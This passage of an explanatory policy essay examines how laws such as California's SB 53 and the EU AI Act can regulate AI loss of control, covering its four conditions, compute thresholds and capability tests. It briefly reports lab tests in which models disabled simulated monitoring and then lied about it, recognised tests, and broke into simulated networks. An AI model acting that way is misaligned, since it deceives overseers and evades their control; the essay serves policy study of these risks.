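# Regulating loss of control of AI: which of its conditions the law can measure, define and enforce

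## The four conditions and the three legal tests

In writing about artificial intelligence, "loss of control" means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised this concern in the 1950s and 1960s. Legislators took it up only in the 2020s, after companies began to sell general-purpose models, which write, program and reason across many subjects. Companies then began to sell agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out long tasks by themselves.

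Simply forbidding loss of control would achieve little, because a ban works through penalties after a breach, and in the worst case nobody would be able to impose them. Laws therefore have to regulate the conditions that make loss of control possible. There are usually thought to be four: a capable system (capability), freedom to act (autonomy), a goal its makers did not intend (goal misspecification) and supervision that fails (oversight failure). They differ a good deal in how far an outsider can measure them, how well a statute can define them, and whether an authority can enforce a rule about them before harm occurs.

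### The strict sense and the loose one

The strict definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts that began at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and distinguishes these from ordinary cases where AI systems do things their users did not want. It also sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes without any system resisting it.

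Statutes use the phrase more loosely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but does not define loss of control. Read literally, the clause covers an agent that escapes its operator's control for ten minutes while running a warehouse machine and breaks someone's arm, even if the operator then switches it off without trouble. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is even broader, with a definition that begins with a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". That would include a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three, unless a court applied the definition's closing words about harm to humanity to every item on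 the list.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to put the rival usages on one scale in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, better known by its main title, the Loss of Control Playbook. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to Apollo Research's short summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the team reviewed 130 publications and drew twelve concrete scenarios from them. They distinguished three degrees of loss of control by placing each scenario on two axes: severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

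- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the economic threshold at which the US Department of Homeland Security treats an event as national. An agent that deletes a firm's customer records, which staff then restore from a backup, would belong here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, though not impossible. One could imagine an agent that copies itself across thousands of rented servers and disrupts hospitals for weeks before engineers clear it out.
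- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. The example in the Playbook is human extinction.

The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* covers the costly end of the bounded degree and all of the strict one, so the Playbook's "strict" is narrower than the strict sense of the term. SB 53's reporting clause also covers some deviation. Stix and colleagues concede that the boundaries are inexact, and their method left out scenarios in which people survive but permanently lose power, because these were too uncertain to score. This gap matters because such scenarios are a large part of what the most worried people fear. The scale is still useful for law. Apollo Research argues that each degree calls for different legal obligations, and that treating them as one invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for grave ones.

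### The four conditions

Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. They discuss separately whether oversight would catch the problem. The four conditions follow this list, with oversight added as the fourth.

*Capability* is what a system can do when it tries. The capabilities relevant to loss of control include finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that confines the system, but not summarising documents. The 2026 report's list includes planning, deception, persuasion, evading monitoring, and making working copies of itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

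*Autonomy* is how much a system may do, with which tools and for how long, without a person approving each step. It depends more on the deployment than on the model. The same model can rent new machines or move files outside the organisation if it has an account with a cloud computing provider, but not if it only answers customer-service questions. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into the importance of the systems an AI interacts with, the channels open to it, and the actions people have authorised it to take.

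*Goal misspecification* arises when the objective a system was trained on or given differs from what its makers wanted. In one experiment described in the 2026 report, researchers trained a system on human feedback about its answers. It became better at convincing the evaluators that its answers were right, but the answers did not become more accurate. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the objective is sound but the system learns a different one. Another group trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Both faults leave a system pursuing something that nobody intended, and a regulator looking from outside could hardly tell them apart.

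*Oversight failure* means that the people and tools watching a system do not detect a problem, or detect it but cannot stop it. For example, a tired engineer might approve an agent's two-hundredth code change of the day without reading it. A system can also cause the failure itself. In laboratory tests where researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled the simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it when questioned.

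### Why the conditions multiply

Each condition alone is fairly harmless. A highly capable system can do little damage without access to anything, and a system with the wrong goals is only a nuisance if it isn't very capable. Loss of control requires all four conditions at once, so regulators can hope to prevent it by acting on whichever one is easiest to influence.

An invented example shows the attraction. Suppose that, for some company's next model, the probability that it is capable enough is 0.5, that it has wide freedom to act 0.4, that it pursues an unintended goal 0.2, and that supervision fails 0.1. If these are independent, the probability of loss of control is

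0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent.

Halving any one of the four factors reduces the total risk to 0.2 per cent. A lawmaker who cannot do anything about goals could therefore get the same benefit by acting on autonomy or supervision, and a rule that brought any factor to zero would remove the risk altogether. However, halving one factor may take more effort than halving another. Cutting oversight failure by five percentage points halves the risk, while cutting capability by five points reduces it by only a tenth.

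The four conditions are not independent. A more capable model is more useful, so its owner has reason to give it more freedom. Stix and colleagues expect that, under commercial and strategic pressure, systems will move into higher-stakes work and receive wider permissions as they improve. A more capable model also has a better chance of evading supervision. Its goals may depend on its capability too. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

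Keep the same averages, then, but let capability carry two of the other conditions with it. Say that a highly capable model gets wide freedom with probability 0.7 and escapes supervision with probability 0.19, while for a weaker model the figures are 0.1 and 0.01. The two cases are equally likely, so the averages are still 0.4 and 0.1. But only the capable model can cause loss of control, and the risk is now

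0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.0133, or 1.3 per cent.

That is more than three times the first answer, though the four averages are the same. A rule's effect also depends on which models it restricts. A law that removed all freedom from weak models and none from capable ones would lower average autonomy from 0.4 to 0.35 without changing the risk. Since capability in reality comes in degrees, each increase may also raise the later factors, so limiting capability could reduce risk by more than its own factor suggests. But developers can also use capable models to watch other models, so progress may strengthen supervision as well as strain it, and nobody knows the net effect.

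The requirement that all four conditions hold also has exceptions. A person might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case the system's goal is what its maker wanted. Stix and colleagues add "pure malfunctions", failures in a powerful and well-connected system that involve no misaligned goal. They argue that such failures might occur even if researchers learned how to align AI systems with human intentions. Goal misspecification is therefore the usual route to loss of control but perhaps not the only one, which is a reason not to rely solely on a rule about goals.

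### How strong the evidence is

Experts disagree about the size of this risk. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think them implausible, because they expect either that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Each of these two arguments denies one condition, which is enough to rule out loss of control if it requires all four.

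In February, the 2026 report concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It based this partly on agents' failure at long tasks, evidence that is now outdated. METR (2026), an evaluation group, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

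*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, was a more formal attempt to weigh the evidence. It sorted 19 studies by eight properties that theorists regard as necessary for loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward), self-preservation, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and strategic deception. Some studies addressed several properties, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to judge. Three authors independently rated each pair on whether the test measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They settled differences by majority vote.

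Each answer was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" answer counted as speculative evidence. Otherwise, mostly "proceed with caution" answers made it weak evidence, for or against a property, and mostly "reasonable" answers made it strong evidence. The team then combined the studies for each property and rated six of the eight "weakly plausible" and situational awareness "weakly implausible". It rated autonomous replication "speculative" because Pan and colleagues had found evidence for it and Black and colleagues had found evidence against it. Only one study, by Phuong and colleagues, gave strong evidence, and it counted against situational awareness.

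This leads to the headline finding that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues decline to turn it into a probability or to combine the eight ratings into one estimate, because there is no tested model of how the properties fit together. The ratings also depend on how strict the raters are, with most of the properties falling to "speculative" under stricter marking, and agency and strategic deception rising to "highly plausible" under more generous marking.

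The review has two weaknesses as a guide to late 2026. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it covers systems that newer ones have overtaken. Its result on situational awareness is also hard to reconcile with the statement by Bengio and colleagues, a few months after that search closed, that models regularly identify test prompts as tests. The conflict is partly about meaning, because a model may recognise a public test from its training data without knowing much about itself. That distinction gives a regulator little reassurance, since a model that recognises a test for either reason may behave differently in it. On the other hand, the review selected studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results, and still found only weak support.

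They recommend that governments spend steadily on better evaluation rather than wait, because the worst outcomes may be irreversible and the evidence can be improved. This spending would cover more realistic test environments, independent evaluators, monitoring and incident reports after release, and tests that give more weight to what models do than to their self-reports. They also warn against requiring the same standard of proof as for simpler risks. Some of the missing evidence may never arrive, since no responsible laboratory would let a model escape to learn whether it could.

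### Measure, define, enforce

When evidence of the danger is weak, it matters more to know what a rule can do. To measure a condition, an outsider must be able to establish a fact about it without relying only on the developer's word. To define it, a statute must set a boundary that a company, a regulator and a court would all interpret in roughly the same way. This can be hard. One of the catastrophic risks in SB 53 involves an AI system acting with "no meaningful human oversight", but "meaningful" leaves open whether a person who glances at a screen once an hour is enough.

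*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, divides enforcement into three questions: whether anyone can observe if a company complies; whether an agency has the legal power, expertise and budget to act; and whether the consequences are sufficient to deter. It notes that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, so money spent on detection may deter more than a larger fine. An unenforceable rule may be worse than none because it gives the illusion of oversight.

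A rule can do well on all three tests and still remove little risk, so passing them doesn't show that a rule is worth having. For example, SB 53 also requires developers to publish the languages that a new frontier model supports. Anyone can check whether they have done so, the term is clear, and the state's attorney general could act on a violation the same week. But the requirement does almost nothing to reduce the risk of loss of control.

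Laws also separate the trigger, which decides whom they cover, from the duty, which decides what those people must do. SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue with its affiliates also exceeds $500 million. The law uses these numbers as proxies for capability. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the risks the framework covers must include a model getting around oversight inside the company. So a law can select companies by one condition and regulate them on another. An objection to the trigger, such as that some dangerous models need less computing, does not apply to the duty.

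Both parts can take the form of a precise rule or a general standard. In traffic law, a speed limit is a rule and the offence of careless driving is a standard. The speed limit is easy to apply, but also easy to stay just under. The offence of careless driving covers cases that no drafter foresaw, but drivers learn its exact meaning only from the courts. In SB 53, the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is a rule, while the exemption for misleading statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances" is a standard. Precision helps most with the tests of definition and enforcement, but a precise rule still depends on accurate measurement.

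The last choice is whether the law acts before harm occurs or after. Curl and Rozenshtein place licensing and testing before release among the measures that prevent harm, and incident reporting among those that respond to it, while liability does some of both, because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand. Prevention is worth more when harm is fast or irreversible, but legislators must then predict the harm, and they may forbid too much. The best timing depends on which of the Playbook's degrees of loss of control is at issue. For a deviation, compensation afterwards may be adequate. For bounded loss of control, compensation comes late and may exceed what any company can pay. For the strict degree, only action beforehand is useful.

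### The laws and bills

Most of the relevant legal texts are less than three years old.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and large ones to also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and, since its final amendment, uses the same size thresholds as California. Illinois's SB 315, which the state had approved by June 2026, requires evaluation by an outside party, which is optional in California and New York. All three laws list loss of control among the risks they address, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

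The European Union's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, assess and reduce their risks, and report incidents. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet those duties and names loss of control as one of four systemic risks.

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent organisations to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate. It would also have auditors certify that large developers follow their frameworks. The bill was still in committee in September, according to the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page on LegiScan, a legislation tracker. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems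 to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu was still calling for its passage on 6 August. Both bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.

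## Training compute and spending as measures of capability

These laws and bills aim at highly capable systems, yet nearly all of them decide whom to cover by counting arithmetic operations or dollars. Part of the reason is that nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer has to settle the size of a training run months ahead, when it reserves the chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a state working group, lists three strengths of training compute: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the companies that run computing facilities may be able to confirm it from outside. Another reason is that a law triggered by dangerous abilities themselves would discourage developers from looking for them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier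 AI Governance*.

How well compute serves as a proxy for capability depends on how closely the two are related. More compute allows larger models and more training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this leads to better performance across various tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, tested the relationship by predicting models' training compute from their scores on standard tests and comparing the predictions with the known figures. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the prediction was 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so test scores alone would have wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold. An error of this size matters little when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of thousands, but it matters a good deal near a threshold. Epoch AI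 also did not use the method on "reasoning" models, which compute at length before answering, because the relationship may be different for them.

### How to count operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training procedure works out a correction. The word "active" is there because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

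A model with one trillion active parameters needs 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so it reaches 10^26 at about 17 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13.

A model with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs far less:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, although the two runs use almost the same amount of text.

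The European Commission (2025) gives a version of this formula in its guidelines on general-purpose models, along with a method that requires no knowledge of the model's design. The second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same rate, 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, or just under four months on 20,000 H100s.

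Deciding what belongs in the total is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, count twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or keep counting if a model goes on learning after release. The Commission has answered some of these questions. Developers must include the compute used to generate synthetic data that they keep private, even for samples they discard, so if they generate 100 samples and keep 10, all 100 count. They may leave out the compute for public synthetic data, safety tests, and experiments whose results they discard. The estimate has to be accurate only to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be over the threshold.

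California's SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications by the developer. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that the later stages made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total in 2025, and many expected that share to grow. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning crosses California's threshold only because the two are added together. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under EU and California rules.

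### The thresholds compared

| Law or bill | Line in operations | Line in money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | For the heavier duties, annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, "large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending; "very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
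| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None | More than $100 million of computing at market price, and at least $500 million in annual revenue from the system |

The European threshold is the most flexible. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) explains that a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The European law can therefore cover the model that used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but the American laws cannot.

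The Commission may also amend the figure itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission had still not committed to a change the following spring. At that point, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

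The three state laws now use the same two numbers, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a common template. New York's original act also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, and set a minimum training cost of $100 million. According to Maldonado, the legislature removed both provisions in March 2026. Because of the revenue condition in all three laws, a company could train an enormous model, use it only for its own research and avoid the heavier duties if it earned almost nothing. This gap matters for loss of control because a model can be dangerous inside the company before it has any customers.

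The FRONTIER Act narrows that gap without closing it. Its definition of development spending takes in training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company books them. But each tier also requires revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors and no product would belong to neither. (The introduced text prints the compute line as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations.)

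The bill's regulator must review the thresholds every two years and may raise them but not lower them. The bill also says the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in algorithmic efficiency. These provisions are in tension because better algorithms allow a smaller training run to produce a dangerous model. That is a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

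The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) prices the computing used to develop a system at the prevailing American cloud rate, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations. At $1 an hour it buys twice as many, so the amount of computing needed to reach the $100 million threshold rises as chips become cheaper to rent. The bill does not specify whether to use the price at the time of development or the current price. If the current price applies, a model could fall below the threshold without being changed. The Secretary could fix this, since the bill requires a yearly update of the definitions. However, the bill covers only companies that offer the system to others, so a model that a developer keeps to itself would again not be covered.

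### Who can check the figures

A compute total is worked out from the developer's own records of chips and running times, model design and training data size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that a reported total is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run. The Commission can at least demand the records. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. These powers give companies a reason to report honestly, but an official would still be checking one company document against another.

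Cloud providers' invoices also show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required providers that hosted very large clusters to file reports. No outside company holds such invoices for a developer that owns its data centres.

Outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 entries, and the group rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It could not rule out that another 22 models also belong on the list. Electricity is a better guide to a company's total computing capacity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts into the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. At half speed, that many chips would perform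 10^26 operations in 33 hours. An outsider who knows a company's total capacity therefore learns very little about whether a particular model crossed a compute threshold.

Revenue is easier to check, because auditors and tax authorities already examine it and listed companies must publish it. Development spending involves more judgement, because the same chips may train a model one week and serve customers the next, and someone has to decide how much of their cost counts as development. The Kill Switch Act's figure would combine a price determined by the government with a quantity taken from the developer's logs, which the Secretary could subpoena.

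### Where compute and capability come apart

Training becomes more efficient over time, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an influential estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency rose 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in a little over two years.

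*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes that this is a steady, general trend. Its experiments left a gap of at least 290-fold between the gains it could account for and the 22,000-fold gain. It also found that gains depend on scale: for runs of only 10^16 operations, progress over the decade might be as little as 20-fold. At the scale of 2023's models, the single change from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer made up 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later finished models that match earlier ones with less compute, but it had too few models of different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale. So 2.7 is usable as a long-run average for large models but is a poor forecast for any particular year.

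As models below a fixed compute threshold improve, the number of models above it also grows. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first was Grok-3, in February 2025. These figures include only separate training runs, so a law that treated every fine-tuned version as a new model would cover many more. A threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover many, most of them well behind the frontier, and still miss some small models that are more capable than many of those it covers.

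Compute at the time of use widens the gap between training compute and capability. A developer can improve a trained model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration, that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if it computes more per answer. Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code do not address this kind of compute.

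Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that GPT-5 later used less compute than its predecessor in the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in a model's first training stage as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong.

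Distillation lets a developer pass on the results of a large training run without repeating it. Suppose a model with one trillion active parameters generates two trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 4 × 10^24 operations. Training a 37-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 4.4 × 10^23. Under the Commission's rules, both amounts count towards the smaller model's total, but the larger model's own training does not, even if it took 10^26 operations. The smaller model's total is therefore less than half the EU's threshold. How much of the larger model's ability it inherits will vary, and the operation count does not measure this.

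Even if a threshold catches the developer of an open-weight model, it misses the people who later decide how much freedom the model has. The developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Someone who downloads it, fine-tunes it cheaply and connects it to powerful tools has used far fewer than 10^26 operations of their own, so SB 53 does not treat them as a frontier developer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability.

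For loss of control, missing a dangerous model is more serious than covering a harmless one, at least while the duties are mainly to publish and report. Unneeded paperwork costs money and takes up regulators' attention. The developers of the largest models are also the most likely to produce the most capable small ones, so regulators can still use a count of training operations to identify the right companies. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so a company may owe duties for its largest model and none for a smaller, more capable one.

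### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would solve this by regulating the company as a whole. Their sample trigger is actual or planned spending of $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Once a company meets it, the rules could cover all of the company's risky activities, including how it uses several small models together, protects valuable algorithms and checks for staff who might sabotage safety systems. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, so no one would need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, as model-based disclosure rules require.

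They argue that such a trigger would need less frequent revision because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The list of companies probably does, but their budgets can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that pace it spends $1 billion in a little over nine days. The sample trigger would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023, and within a few years it may cover many companies far from the frontier.

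A company might also split itself into subsidiaries that each spend less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of disregarding such divisions, and that an attempt would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already count a company and its affiliates together.

They concede that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to small companies with systems behind the frontier, and argue only that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. Efficient training strengthens this objection because it lowers the budget that a dangerous model requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes generic thresholds based on developer size as generally undesirable in current conditions.

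A spending rule also has to define which research counts toward the limit. The sample definition covers work on models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company near the limit could dispute that wording for years. This problem is probably smaller than that of deciding which operations count toward a compute limit, because the companies that matter most exceed any plausible spending limit many times over.

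### Compute as a trigger and as a cap

Training compute is still useful as a trigger if lawmakers rely on it only for limited purposes. It gives early notice of a large training run, and a regulator can apply a compute threshold without first settling what makes a model dangerous. The California working group would use it, if at all, as an initial filter for deciding who deserves closer scrutiny, and direct tests of capability could then refine the selection. The design of the filter matters as much as the number. American laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute threshold and a financial one, so a developer that falls below either is exempt. Applying the duties to developers that meet either threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a possibility, would cover both a company with a huge model and no revenue and a rich company with a small but capable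 model. Letting regulators designate models below the threshold, as in the EU, or lower the threshold itself would help with the remaining cases.

A cap forbids training above a certain amount of compute, or allows it only under supervision, in the hope of limiting capability itself. This is much harder than using the same number to trigger duties. None of the enacted laws described here sets such a cap, but several proposed international agreements would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers eight sets of proposals, with suggested thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Developers would have more reason to cheat on a cap than on a trigger, because obeying a cap means giving up the model rather than taking on duties, so a government could not rely on the developer's own logs.

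Enforcement would require monitoring known computing facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are feasible even for a low cap, because inspectors can cut the power to a facility and only a few firms can make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips is harder. In Epoch AI's data, which they use, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known owner, but the facility is known for only 15 per cent of the total. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

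A compute cap at the upper end of the proposed range is much easier to police than one at the lower end. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s take nearly eight months to perform 10^26 operations but only 23 days to perform 10^25. A thousand chips could perform 10^24 in the same 23 days, in a building that might well go unnoticed in satellite images. Whether the higher cap would prevent anything depends on what a model trained just below it can do.

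*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two requirements for a cap on training compute: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model trainable below the cap must be harmless. Distributed training threatens the first requirement by spreading one run over many small sites. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size of a cluster, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but lower limits make monitoring more intrusive, and skilled evaders might disguise the traffic. More efficient training, distillation and extra compute at the time of use threaten the second requirement. If training efficiency kept improving at its average rate of 2.7-fold a year for five years, a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run with about 150 times as many operations does today.

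That projection may be too pessimistic about a cap. If efficiency gains are larger at larger scales, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, capping the size of training runs would also slow those gains. But the same paper attributes most past progress to a few design changes, and a cap would give developers a strong reason to look for another.

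## Capability tests and company safety frameworks

Training compute shows how much computation went into a model, but someone has to test the model to learn what it can do. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model harmful tasks in a controlled setting and record which ones it completes. The leading developers have based their safety policies on such tests since 2023, and several legislatures have since made such policies a legal requirement. As a result, the law now regulates capability mostly through thresholds that the companies set themselves.

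### From a harmful ability to a decision

Testers first choose an ability that could contribute to harm. One example is breaking into computer networks, since a system that can do this may be able to escape the network that confines it or take over other machines to run on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, measures this ability with cyber ranges. AISI describes these as expert-built simulated networks with weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in sequence.

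The tasks have to be hard enough to tell models apart. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route in, so a model has to find an unintended weakness.

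Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it suitable tools, let it work for a long time and try again when it fails. They often also switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. AISI did this for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy network in every completed run, according to AISI's blog post of 1 December 2026, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

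The score must then be compared with a threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A simulated network is not a real-world critical system, so somebody must judge what success on a simulated network implies about real systems. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it designated Astra its first Critical model. AISI's results three months later support that rating.

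The last step is to decide on safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical rating, and the company had already begun to tighten its controls while the rating was uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. That much overhead gives a company some reason to prefer a low rating.

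### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon is not tied to one harmful ability. It measures how long a task a model can complete, where the length is the time a skilled person needs. Researchers have people do a large set of tasks, record their times, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

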